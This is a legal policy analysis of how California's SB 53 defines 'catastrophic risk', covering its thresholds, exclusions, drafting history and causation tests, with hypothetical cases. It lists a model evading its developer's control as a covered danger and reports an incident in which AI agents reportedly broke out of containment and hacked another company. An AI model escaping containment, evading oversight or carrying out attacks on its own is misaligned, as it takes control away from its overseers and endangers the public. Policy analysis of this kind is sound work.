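# What California's SB 53 leaves out of "catastrophic risk": exclusions and causation limits

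## What SB 53 requires and how it defines catastrophic risk

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers the safety of the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. A year before signing it, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Developers have to explain how they handle certain dangers, report certain incidents and leave employees free to report dangers, but no model has to meet a safety standard before release. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the idea behind the law is that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management, gives government bodies the means to check their claims, and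 uses the resulting evidence to improve later policy.

Most of the duties depend on a single defined term, "catastrophic risk", in section 22757.11(c) of the Business and Professions Code. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the final text of the law, sets several conditions in its definition, and a risk must meet all of them to qualify, however bad the harm would be. No court is known to have interpreted the definition, and several of its key words are undefined, so any reading is partly inference.

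### Who has to comply

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model of the kind that runs a chatbot) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

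Few companies pass both thresholds. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* put the number at about five to eight, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also wrongly states that no existing model had reached 10^26 operations. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, cited outside estimates that a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, already exceeded that figure in October 2025. They expected other major laboratories to pass it soon.

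The thresholds also exclude some models and developers before the definition of catastrophic risk comes into play. Singer and Phillips-Robins pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models fell below the compute threshold although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American ones. Business groups also objected to the thresholds while the bill was pending. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted the law to focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. The Legislature partly conceded the point in its findings, writing that smaller developers may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

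California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the thresholds every year, starting by January 1, 2027. Its mandate covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "catastrophic risk", so that term has no scheduled review even though it is central to the law.

### The definition, condition by condition

A risk is a catastrophic risk only if all of the following hold:

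1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. It comes from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
3. The danger is that this work will "materially contribute" to the harm.
4. The harm reaches a set size: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion.
5. All of that harm arises from a single incident.
6. In that incident the model is doing at least one of three things: (A) giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon; (B) carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; (C) evading the control of its developer or user.
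7. The risk does not come from one of three excluded sources: information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from somewhere other than a foundation model; lawful activity of the federal government; or harm by a model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it.

The definition covers risks, so it can apply before anyone is hurt. Short summaries tend to omit this, as when Fortune (2026) described catastrophic risks as "incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage". That wording describes incidents rather than the risk of them, and it also leaves out serious injuries. The statute does not define "foreseeable" or "material". Most likely they have their ordinary legal meanings, so a risk counts if a reasonable developer would foresee it and consider it large enough to affect a decision. The four activities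 in the second condition are broad. "Storage" covers the risk that someone steals a model the company never released, and "use" covers the company's internal use of a model.

The third condition, material contribution, is the causal link between the model and the harm, which the statute also does not define. The harm threshold is more exact. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together toward the threshold of more than 50 people. Property may be tangible or intangible, but under section 22757.16 a fall in the value of equity, such as a drop in share price, is not damage to or loss of property, so it does not count toward the billion-dollar threshold.

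The words "a single incident" may exclude more than any of the listed exclusions. Suppose a model runs a telephone scam without supervision and takes $20,000 from each of 100,000 people. The total is $2 billion, and theft by false pretense is on the list of conduct. Yet if each call is a separate incident, the losses are not added together, and the largest is $20,000, far below the threshold. The Legislature did not define "incident", so a lawyer for the state could argue that one automated campaign, launched by one instruction, is one incident with 100,000 victims. The law's direction that courts construe it liberally to carry out its purposes would support that argument. The counterargument is that "single" has to exclude something, and a reading that merges every connected harm would give the word little effect.

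The three kinds of listed conduct match three dangers in the Legislature's findings: AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The condition about human oversight applies only to the second kind of conduct, cyberattacks and crimes. Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon has no such condition, so the risk counts even if a person oversees the model at every step of building a nerve agent. A cyberattack in which a person directs the model step by step is probably outside the definition.

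The exclusions come last in the definition. Each excludes only the risk from a particular source, so one model can pose both an excluded risk and a catastrophic risk. The exclusions entered the bill late, largely to meet objections from its opponents.

Two of the exclusions are easy to read too broadly. The government exclusion covers only lawful activity of the federal government, so lawful conduct by a state police force, a city, a foreign army or a private company is not exempt. The software exclusion is limited to harm by a model "in combination with other software", but the law firm Goodwin (2025) told clients that the definition leaves out "harm when the model did not materially contribute". In many cases the result is the same, since a risk without material contribution already fails the third condition. But Goodwin's wording makes the exclusion look like a general causation defense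 separate from the main test, though the Legislature wrote no such defense.

Section 1107 of the Labor Code repeats the definition almost word for word for the whistleblower rules, but replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model" throughout. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report a catastrophic risk from one of the company's smaller models.

### What the term triggers

Six duties use the term. They do not all fall on the same companies.

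| Duty | Who owes it | How "catastrophic risk" comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The framework consists of protocols to assess, manage and mitigate catastrophic risks |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | All frontier developers | Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results |
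| Send summaries of assessments of internal use to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) | Large frontier developers | The summaries cover catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models |
| Report critical safety incidents to OES | All frontier developers | Two of the four kinds of incident depend on the term |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement | All frontier developers | The ban covers statements about catastrophic risk and its management; for large developers it also covers compliance with the framework |
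| Neither silence nor punish covered employees who report a danger | All frontier developers | The danger must result from a catastrophic risk, unless the employee is reporting a breach of the act |

The law's central requirement is the framework, in which a large developer must describe, among other things, the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations it applies, its use of outside assessors, and how it handles models that get around internal oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The state does not prescribe the thresholds or mitigations. Smaller frontier developers have to disclose little. Their transparency reports must include such details as a website, a release date, supported languages and intended uses, but need not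 mention catastrophic risk.

Developers must send OES summaries of their internal-use assessments every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule and tell OES in writing. Incident reports are due within 15 days of discovery. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted when the law passed that the bar for a reportable incident is high. After OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the state considered the event below the reporting threshold, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

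The ban on misleading statements exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. This makes the definition of catastrophic risk useful to companies. A developer that writes "our model poses no catastrophic risk" is making a claim about the statutory term, with all its conditions and exclusions, so the claim can be true of a model that an ordinary reader would call very dangerous.

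Breaking these rules can cost a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies to a missing or deficient document, a prohibited statement, an unreported incident, or a failure to follow the company's own framework. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have duties under the chapter, but it sets no civil penalty for them. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, but as the law firm Steptoe points out, the act gives no one a private right to enforce its other provisions.

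In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53's penalty for developers that break their own frameworks. It alleged that OpenAI had released its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework called for at the model's level of cybersecurity risk. Fortune reported the allegation and OpenAI's objection to how the group read the framework's wording.

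### One case through all the conditions

In a hypothetical case, a large frontier developer is about to sell access to a frontier model that can work on its own for days. During testing on a replica of a railway's signaling network, the model was given a one-line instruction. It found a flaw, broke in and set two trains on the same track. The company's analysts think a criminal could do this to a real railway, and that a collision would kill or seriously injure about 80 people.

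The risk is foreseeable, because the company's own testers have watched it happen. It is also very probably material, and it would come from deployment of a frontier model. The model's material contribution looks clear, since it finds the flaw and carries out the attack, while the criminal supplies only the goal. The collision is a single incident and harms 80 people, more than the threshold of 50. (Four attacks in different months with 20 victims each would most likely fail this requirement.) The conduct is a cyberattack, and nobody supervises the model while it works. If the criminal instead chose each target and approved each command, the risk would probably fall outside the definition, even with the same 80 victims.

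None of the exclusions removes the risk from this attack. The manufacturer's signaling manual is on the internet, so any risk from the model reciting it is excluded, but the risk from the attack remains because breaking into a network is an act, not a piece of information. The exclusion for federal activity doesn't apply because the attacker isn't a federal agency. The model does use an ordinary network scanner, which is other software, but the exclusion for combined harm applies only where the model did not materially contribute, and here it carried out most of the attack. The railway's shares might lose $2 billion after the crash, but the equity rule doesn't change the result because the number of victims already meets the threshold. If the trains had been empty and the crash had destroyed $300 million of track and rolling stock, the equity rule would have kept the risk outside the definition,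 because the share losses would not count and the damage would be $700 million short of the $1 billion threshold.

So the risk counts as catastrophic under SB 53. The company must handle it as its framework requires, summarize the assessment and its results in the transparency report, and say nothing materially misleading about the risk. The company may then release the model if its framework allows it.

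## How the exclusions entered the law

Two of SB 53's three exclusions began in SB 1047, a bill vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model (broadly, one that cost more than $100 million to train) if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The exclusions narrowed what counted as a critical harm, and so would have narrowed the ban. In SB 53, similar exclusions limit only what companies have to assess, disclose and report.

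### "Critical harm" in SB 1047

The version of SB 1047 that both houses passed defined critical harm to include mass casualties from a CBRN weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure (California Legislature, *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions*, 2024). The definition also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with "limited human oversight" and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. A catch-all added "other grave harms" of comparable severity. SB 53 has no catch-all and doubles the damage threshold, but it lists the danger of a model evading control, which SB 1047 did not name.

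The exclusions in the two texts differ in these ways:

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Public information: who must be able to get it | "an ordinary person", for whom it is "reasonably publicly accessible" | No particular person; it must be "publicly accessible" |
| Public information: how close the match must be | No requirement | "in a substantially similar form" |
| Public information: which sources count | Any except "a covered model or covered model derivative" | Any except "a foundation model" |
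| Other software: what the model must not have materially contributed to | "the other software's ability to cause or materially enable the harm" | "the harm" |
| The developer's own role | Excludes harm that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model did not cause or materially enable | No separate exclusion |
| Federal government | No exclusion | Excludes its "lawful activity" |

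The "ordinary person" wording was a late addition to SB 1047. Earlier drafts exempted harm from publicly accessible information without saying who had to be able to access it. Calvin explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He wrote that under the new wording, the bill would still cover harm from a model's expert synthesis of obscure virology papers, because only people with highly specialized skills could otherwise produce it.

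SB 53's exclusion drops the reference to an ordinary person and instead requires that the information be public in a "substantially similar form." Calvin's virology case probably has the same result under both bills, because no public document contains the synthesis, but other cases differ. Suppose a specialist journal once printed a complete recipe for a toxin that only a trained chemist could find and understand. If a model repeats the recipe, SB 1047 would probably have covered the harm, while SB 53 excludes the risk. If the steps are instead scattered across fifty websites that anyone can find, SB 1047 might have excluded the harm, because an ordinary person could get each step. SB 53 probably covers the risk, because no public source has the assembled plan.

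SB 53 is stricter with developers than SB 1047 about which sources count as public. Under SB 1047, a developer could have argued that its model's answer was already available from a small, cheap chatbot, because such a chatbot was not a covered model. SB 53 rules out that argument because no foundation model of any size counts as a public source.

SB 53's exclusion for other software is also narrower than SB 1047's. Suppose a model identifies the hospitals least able to withstand an attack, and attackers then lock those hospitals' files with ordinary ransomware that the model neither wrote nor improved. SB 53 does not exclude this harm, because the model contributed to it, but SB 1047 might have, because the model arguably added nothing to the ransomware's ability to cause it.

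SB 1047 had one more exclusion, for harm that the developer's own conduct did not cause or materially enable. Calvin's example was a bad actor who turns a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built the dangerous one from scratch. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often have looked for a "but-for cause", which means asking whether the harm would have happened without the developer. Goodwin's summary wrongly suggests that SB 53 contains a general causation defense like this one.

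Calvin attributed the August 2024 amendments to talks with industry, academics and the open-source community but did not say who proposed which change. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported that Anthropic had suggested some of the changes in the version that passed.

### The California Report and marginal risk

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. In its final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), the group advised policymakers to "center their calculus around the marginal risk", the risk that foundation models add beyond what society is used to from older technologies such as search engines. If two amateurs in a thousand could make a certain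 poison with a search engine, and five in a thousand could with a chatbot, the marginal risk comes from the additional three.

In California's earlier debate, the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* had already justified the exclusion for public information by explaining that the bill covered "only" marginal risks and not "bioweapon cookbooks that are easily googleable".

Marginal risk is also the official reason for the scope of SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, quoted the working group's advice and wrote that the bill defined catastrophic risk as it did "to that end". The July bill had no exclusions, so the committee was defending the harm threshold and the list of dangerous capabilities. It argued that each of these capabilities had required expert knowledge before frontier models. In September, when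 the bill had exclusions, the committee repeated the passage with few changes and did not extend the argument to them.

The argument also fits some parts of the definition better than others. A count of victims measures how bad a harm is, not how much AI added to the risk. The exclusion for public information comes closest to a test of marginal risk, because it compares a model's output with what people could already get elsewhere. The match is still imperfect, since marginal risk is a matter of degree, while the exclusion either applies to a piece of information or does not.

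### What changed between July and September 2025

PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* (2025), a log of the bill's progress, lists amended versions dated July 8, July 17, September 2 and September 5. The definition changed considerably between the first and last of these dates:

| | July 8 | September 5 |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Property | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, ignoring falls in the value of equity |
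| Which harm counts together | Harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Harm from a "single incident" |
| Models | Any foundation model of a large developer | Frontier models only |
| Dangerous conduct | A separate definition of "dangerous capability" | A list inside the definition of catastrophic risk |
| Cyberattacks | The capacity to "conduct or assist in" one | Carrying one out without meaningful human oversight |
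| Exclusions | None | Public information, federal activity, other software |

The cut from 100 people to 50 is the only change in the table that clearly widened the law, and it came first. The committee's amendments for the July 16 hearing included it, and the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a floor analysis of the September 2 version, already used the lower number. The committee explained its main July amendments at length but gave no reason for this one.

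The exclusions were most likely added to the bill on September 5. They appear in the committee's analysis of the September 5 version but not in the floor analysis of the September 2 version. The date is slightly uncertain because the committee listed every change since July together, including one that was already in the September 2 version, the increase in the revenue threshold to $500 million.

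The committee described the merger of the two definitions as "narrowing and refining", and the merger greatly narrowed the coverage of cyberattacks. The July text required only that the incident involve a model's capacity to assist in an attack. An attack in which a hacker used a model to write the malicious code, and directed it at every step, would have met that condition. The final text probably excludes that attack because it requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight.

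The deletion of "scheme, or course of conduct" matters for the telephone scam in the previous section, which involved 100,000 separate thefts. Under the July wording, the calls would have formed one scheme, and the combined losses would have passed the threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) described a June 2024 draft of the older bill that also counted damage from cyberattacks "over multiple related incidents". A court that considers drafting history could infer from the deletion that legislators did not want separate harms added together, which would weaken the argument that one automated campaign is a single incident. But it could also conclude that they removed a redundant phrase.

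### Who asked for the exclusions

The committee wrote in September that the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". Its list of changes includes the exclusions for public information and federal activity, and the equity rule on share prices. The list omits the exclusion for other software, although the bill contained that exclusion by then. The committee did not say which opponent asked for which change.

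A letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and allied technology trade groups, which the committee printed in July, comes closest to explaining where the exclusions came from. The coalition called the definition of catastrophic risk too broad and gave examples of what it should leave out. Three of them closely resemble the later exclusions: "publicly available data", "nonmaterial contribution" and "federation operation", which is probably a slip for federal operations. The coalition also wanted to leave out blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats, but the definition still covers extortion, theft by false pretense and cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight.

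In the same letter, the coalition objected to the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct", arguing that it contradicted "single incident" and vastly expanded the bill. By September, the bill no longer contained the phrase. The coalition also urged legislators to adopt the working group's marginal-risk standard, complaining that the bill covered dangers that computers and the internet already posed.

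This is good evidence that the trade groups wanted the exclusions, but it doesn't prove that their letter led to them, since the groups named subjects without proposing wording. The final wording on public information and other software is so close to SB 1047 that the drafters probably started from that bill. The exclusion for federal activity has no counterpart in SB 1047, so the letter is the best available clue to its origin. It is unclear who wanted the equity rule. SB 1047 had nothing like it, and opponents did not ask for it in the letters that the committee printed.

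Other objections to the definition had less effect. The Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, called the definition "vague and overreaching" and singled out evasion of human control as a highly abstract risk, but evasion of control stayed in the law.

By September the Chamber of Commerce coalition was thanking legislators for "improvements made to the bill over the last several weeks", but it still opposed the bill unless they amended it further. Its remaining objections concerned developer size, models that other companies modify, confidentiality, whistleblowers and penalties. In the parts of its letter that the committee printed, the coalition no longer asked for new exclusions from catastrophic risk.

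### A sensible focus or a concession

The argument for the exclusions is that they focus attention on what AI adds. If a model repeats a page from a chemistry textbook, formally assessing that output costs money without making anyone safer. Supporters of the stricter 2024 bill had accepted the same principle, which had greater consequences in that bill. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which sponsored both bills, were still listed as sponsors of SB 53 after the September amendments, and Anthropic wrote in support. The sponsors' listing is only weak evidence that they approved, because the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

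The first argument against the exclusions is that the committee attributed them to opposition, not to marginal risk. They were also part of a package that removed independent audits, cut the maximum penalty and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. The working group had stressed independent evaluation, and the committee acknowledged that the deleted audits were consistent with this, so the working group's report cannot justify the package as a whole.

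Marginal risk is a good reason to exclude public information, and a fair one to exclude harm to which the model contributed little. It doesn't explain the exclusion for federal activity, since an AI system can add as much danger when a federal agency uses it as when anyone else does. It doesn't explain the equity rule either. Both may have other justifications, but the committee didn't offer any.

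The exclusions alone do not show that industry simply weakened the bill. Two of them already existed in a tougher bill, and SB 53's version of the exclusion for other software is stricter with developers than the original. The deletions are better evidence of a concession. The July text covered an automated fraud against 100,000 people, and the final text may not. A search engine does not pose that danger, so legislators using a definition based on marginal risk had good reason to keep it covered.

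## Material contribution and harm done together with other software

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk uses the phrase "materially contribute" twice, with a different contributor each time. In the main clause, the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model must materially contribute to the harm. In the other-software exclusion, the contributor is the model itself. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the act, the exclusion covers "harm caused by a frontier model in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm".

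Summaries of the law tend to leave out this difference. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described a risk that "the frontier model will materially contribute" to deaths, whereas the statute refers to the developer's conduct. Goodwin wrote "could cause" instead of "materially contribute". *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, uses "contribute" without "materially".

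The difference matters to a company that keeps an unreleased model on a badly protected server. If a thief copies the model and uses it in an attack, the company's storage of the model has contributed to the harm. A reader of Mayer Brown's version would look only at what the model did during the attack.

### Whether the exclusion adds anything

The other-software exclusion seems redundant, because a risk without material contribution already fails the main clause. California judges try to avoid readings that make part of a law useless. *Code of Civil Procedure section 1858*, as published by Public.Law, codifies this principle: a judge should, if possible, choose a construction that "will give effect to all" provisions. The California Supreme Court repeated the principle in *People v. Valencia* (2017), saying that courts avoid surplusage "whenever possible", as quoted on the legal research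 site Alexi.

On that principle, the exclusion should remove some risk that the main clause would otherwise include. It can do so when a developer's deployment of a model contributes materially to harm but the model itself does not. Suppose a developer sells an AI assistant together with a connector, a small program that gives the assistant administrator rights on customers' machines. A criminal writes a worm without any AI. The worm spreads through the connector to 200,000 machines and destroys $2 billion of factory equipment in one night. On 40 of those machines, the infection comes from the assistant, which the worm caused to pass it on without human supervision. The developer's deployment contributed a great deal to the harm, since customers installed the connector in order to use the model, but the model itself passed on only 40 of the 200,000 infections. The main clause arguably covers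 this risk, and the exclusion then removes it.

The example depends on treating the connector as part of the model's deployment, which is debatable. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for purposes that include "combination with other software". This leaves open whether software that the developer ships with the model is part of the deployment. If it isn't, the main clause probably doesn't cover the worm either, which would make the exclusion redundant.

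A court could accept that. In *People v. Rizo*, a case about the sale of false citizenship documents, Justice Brown (2000) wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court that the rule against surplusage is only a guide. The court preferred a reading that left one word of the statute as "a minor redundancy" to one that defeated the voters' intent.

The drafting history supports the view that the exclusion only clarifies the bill, though no legislator is known to have explained its purpose. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that the bill already required a material contribution in July 2025. Legislators could therefore meet the Chamber of Commerce coalition's complaint about "nonmaterial contribution" by repeating that requirement, and the committee did not list the exclusion among the changes that narrowed the bill in September.

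Even if the exclusion is redundant, it helps show what "materially" means. Its wording implies that a model can help cause harm "in combination with other software" without contributing materially. So a model's contribution isn't material just because the model played some part in the events that led to the harm.

### Three readings of "materially contribute"

SB 53 requires more than a place in the chain of causes, but it doesn't say how much more. It defines neither "material" nor "contribute", and the committee explained the definition of "catastrophic risk" at length without discussing the phrase "materially contribute". The obvious place to look for a meaning is California tort law, which has two established tests. A looser test could also be built from it.

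Under the but-for test, conduct is not a cause if the harm would have happened without it. In *State Department of State Hospitals v. Superior Court* (2015), the California Supreme Court confirmed that this test governs factual causation unless there are several independent causes.

The substantial-factor test is California's general standard for causation, and judges explain it to juries using the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025). A factor is substantial if a reasonable person would think it contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. An optional last sentence adds the but-for test, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The Judicial Council tells judges to omit this sentence when two forces operated independently and either alone would have been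 enough to cause the harm. For example, suppose two people separately light fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire would have burned it down alone. Both fires are causes under the substantial-factor test, even though neither would be under the but-for test.

California's Supreme Court chose this test over an older instruction in a case about a drowning. Damechie Mitchell, a 12-year-old who could not swim, went to a lake with a friend's family and died after a paddleboard tipped in deep water. The jury was given the older instruction, which used a but-for test, and found that the family had been negligent but that the negligence had not caused the death. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales*, Chief Justice Lucas (1991) rejected the instruction, partly because it could lead jurors to consider only the cause nearest to the harm in time or space. This concern applies to AI because a model's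 advice may come months before anyone is hurt.

Lucas also addressed very small contributions. The opinion quotes a legal treatise's example of someone who throws a lighted match into a forest fire, a "quite insignificant contribution" that is not a substantial factor. But it also states that if the harm would not have happened without the defendant, the defendant should not use the word "substantial" to escape liability by arguing that its part was small.

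An asbestos case shows most clearly how small a contribution can count. Charles Rutherford worked at a naval shipyard for 40 years, breathed dust from many companies' products and died of lung cancer. The jury assigned 1.2 percent of the fault to one manufacturer, Owens-Illinois. Justice Baxter (1997), in *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc*, found no error serious enough to overturn the finding of liability, and wrote that a contribution need only be "more than negligible or theoretical". A share of fault is not quite the same as a share of causation, but the case clearly does not require a large role.

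The looser reading keeps that low threshold but drops the but-for sentence. Any contribution that is more than trivial would then be material, even if the same harm would have occurred without it. This is not a separate test in California injury law. However, its "more than trivial" wording has a basis in both CACI 430 and the criminal instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 240. Causation* (2006), which defines a substantial factor as "more than a trivial or remote factor".

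SB 53's rules on retaliation against whistleblowers give the looser reading some support. Even after an employee proves a "contributing factor" behind the punishment, the employer can win by proving that it would have acted the same way for independent reasons. Under that provision, then, a factor can contribute to an outcome that would have happened anyway. However, the retaliation rule lacks the word "materially" and concerns an employer's motives.

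A court would most likely choose the substantial-factor test. It is already California's general standard, and the state's judges have used "material" and "substantial" together. An earlier decision that Lucas quoted calls a cause "a material element and a substantial factor" in an event. A strict but-for test fits less well with the law's direction that courts construe it liberally. Still, a developer's lawyer would point out that the substantial-factor test usually includes the but-for test, so the choice between them changes the result only in unusual cases.

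All these tests need adjusting before a developer can use them. Courts made them for harm that has already happened, where a jury knows who was hurt and can work backwards. A developer assessing a new model has only scenarios, so it has to ask how much the model would contribute in each one and, separately, how likely each one is. An injured plaintiff must show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm, which sets how sure a jury must be about a past event. If a developer confused the two questions and applied that standard to the likelihood of a scenario, it would exclude almost every catastrophe, because hardly any is more likely than not to happen.

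*Rutherford* is the closest thing to a forward-looking precedent. Because nobody can trace a cancer to a particular asbestos fiber, the court allowed plaintiffs to prove causation by showing that a product contributed substantially to their risk of the disease. The case is only an analogy, because the holding is limited to cancers from asbestos and the harm had already happened: Rutherford died before the jury decided the case.

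Another difference is that "conduct" in CACI 430 means a culpable act or omission, such as negligence, while SB 53's definition doesn't require fault. So a developer that has taken every reasonable precaution can still have a catastrophic risk to assess and disclose.

### When a risk is foreseeable and material

For a risk to be catastrophic under SB 53, both the risk and the model's contribution to the harm must be material. The definition therefore excludes a harm that the model would cause entirely by itself but that has a negligible chance of happening. It also excludes a very likely harm that the model has almost nothing to do with.

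A small probability does not make a risk immaterial if the harm would be large enough. Suppose a developer thinks that, within a year, its model has a one in three chance of causing an accident that seriously injures 60 people, and a one in 5,000 chance of helping someone release a pathogen that kills 100,000. Each risk averages 20 victims a year. The accident is plainly a material risk, and it would be odd to call the pathogen release immaterial when its expected toll is the same and its worst case is so much worse.

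The act supports weighing risks by size in one passage, a legislative finding that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Findings aren't operative rules, and "scale" could refer to probability as well as to the number of victims. But that sentence would make it hard to defend a developer that ignored every unlikely disaster.

The size of the harm cannot be the only test of whether a risk is material. Every risk in the definition already involves harm above the threshold, so the word "material" would then exclude nothing. It probably excludes risks such as a one-in-a-billion chance of 51 injuries. SB 53 doesn't set a number for the boundary, and large developers set their own thresholds in their frameworks, so two companies with the same estimate could disagree about whether it is a catastrophic risk.

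Foreseeability most likely depends on what a reasonable developer would foresee, so a company cannot avoid the law by not testing its models. A risk can be foreseeable even if the developer didn't predict the exact attacker or target. If its tests show that a model can break into industrial control systems, an attack on a dam is foreseeable even if nobody at the company thought of dams. A risk can also become foreseeable after release, for example when researchers publish a reliable way around a model's safeguards.

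### An agent product with three parts

The three readings of "materially contribute" give different results for only a few products. Suppose a company sells an AI agent that security firms use to test industrial networks. A frontier model plans the work, a smaller model below the compute threshold writes the code, and an ordinary program runs it. The company is considering whether a criminal could obtain an account, type one line and leave the agent to attack a waterworks. It estimates that the attack would take 100 steps and seriously injure 70 people with an overdose of chlorine. The risk is foreseeable and material, so the remaining question is whether the frontier model would materially contribute to the injuries, which depends on how the product divides the work among its components.

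| What the frontier model does | But-for test | Substantial-factor test | More-than-trivial reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans 60 steps that the smaller model could not plan | Contributes | Contributes | Contributes |
| Performs one step, reading an error message without which the attack would stall | Contributes | Contributes | Contributes |
| Plans 60 steps, but the smaller model would have taken over and succeeded if it had been missing | Does not | Probably does not | Contributes |
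| Plans a complete attack while the smaller model plans another, and the program launches both at once, either being enough to injure all 70 people | Does not | Contributes | Contributes |
| Performs one step, tidying the layout of a log file | Does not | Does not | Does not |

The frontier model's share of the work doesn't by itself determine whether its contribution is material. Reading the error message and tidying the log file are each one step in a hundred, but under every interpretation only the first is a material contribution. A developer that defended the model's reading of the error message by saying "our model did only 1 percent of the attack" would be making the argument that Lucas warned against.

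The simultaneous attacks are like the two fires. The Judicial Council of California quotes *Major v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2017), in which a court also applied the exception for independent causes to more than two causes, where only some of them together were enough to cause the harm. If the agent had three planning models and any two could carry out the attack, each would probably count as a contributor, even though removing any one of them would not stop the attack.

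The hardest case is one where a smaller model would have done the planning if the frontier model had not. The exception for the two fires doesn't apply here, because it covers only forces that were actually operating, and the smaller model never planned anything. Under the ordinary substantial-factor test, the frontier model therefore doesn't count as a cause, since the smaller model would have led to the same harm.

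Suppose five companies sell equally capable models. Each could argue that a criminal denied its model would have used one of the other four, so its model made no difference. If the argument works for one company, it works for all five, and no developer counts as contributing to an attack that any of the five models could be used to carry out. SB 53 does not count other foundation models as public sources, which gives a court good reason to reject the same comparison when deciding causation. But the Legislature wrote that restriction only for information, so the question is open.

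The smaller model and the program that runs the code are both "other software" in the ordinary sense, although SB 53 doesn't define the term. Nearly every AI agent works with other software, so the phrase excludes little by itself. The exclusion depends on whether the frontier model contributed materially, and on at least one reading it does in every version except the log-file one. The log-file version would probably fall outside "catastrophic risk" for another reason too, because the listed conduct requires "engaging in" a cyberattack, and a model that only arranges a log is hardly doing that.

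The answer should be the same if an outside company builds the agent. Because "deploy" includes making a model available for combination with other software, a frontier developer that rents out its model for such products is deploying it. The outside company's choices affect how much the model contributes and how foreseeable the attack is, but the deployment is still the developer's conduct.

### People between the model and the harm

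A model rarely harms anyone without a person's decision also playing a part, and developers may argue that the person is the real cause. California injury law gives that argument little support because it starts from the premise that several people can cause the same harm. Under the Judicial Council of California's instruction on multiple causes, *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor in the harm remains responsible even if someone or something else was one too. The instruction is written for negligence, and courts sometimes limit responsibility on public policy grounds even where factual causation is clear.

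SB 53's text is better evidence than the analogy. The listed conduct includes expert-level assistance with a CBRN weapon, which implies that someone receives the assistance. If a model's contribution stopped counting once the recipient decided to build or release the weapon, the law would cover almost no weapons assistance. So the Legislature must have meant the contribution to count even when at least one criminal acts between the model and the harm.

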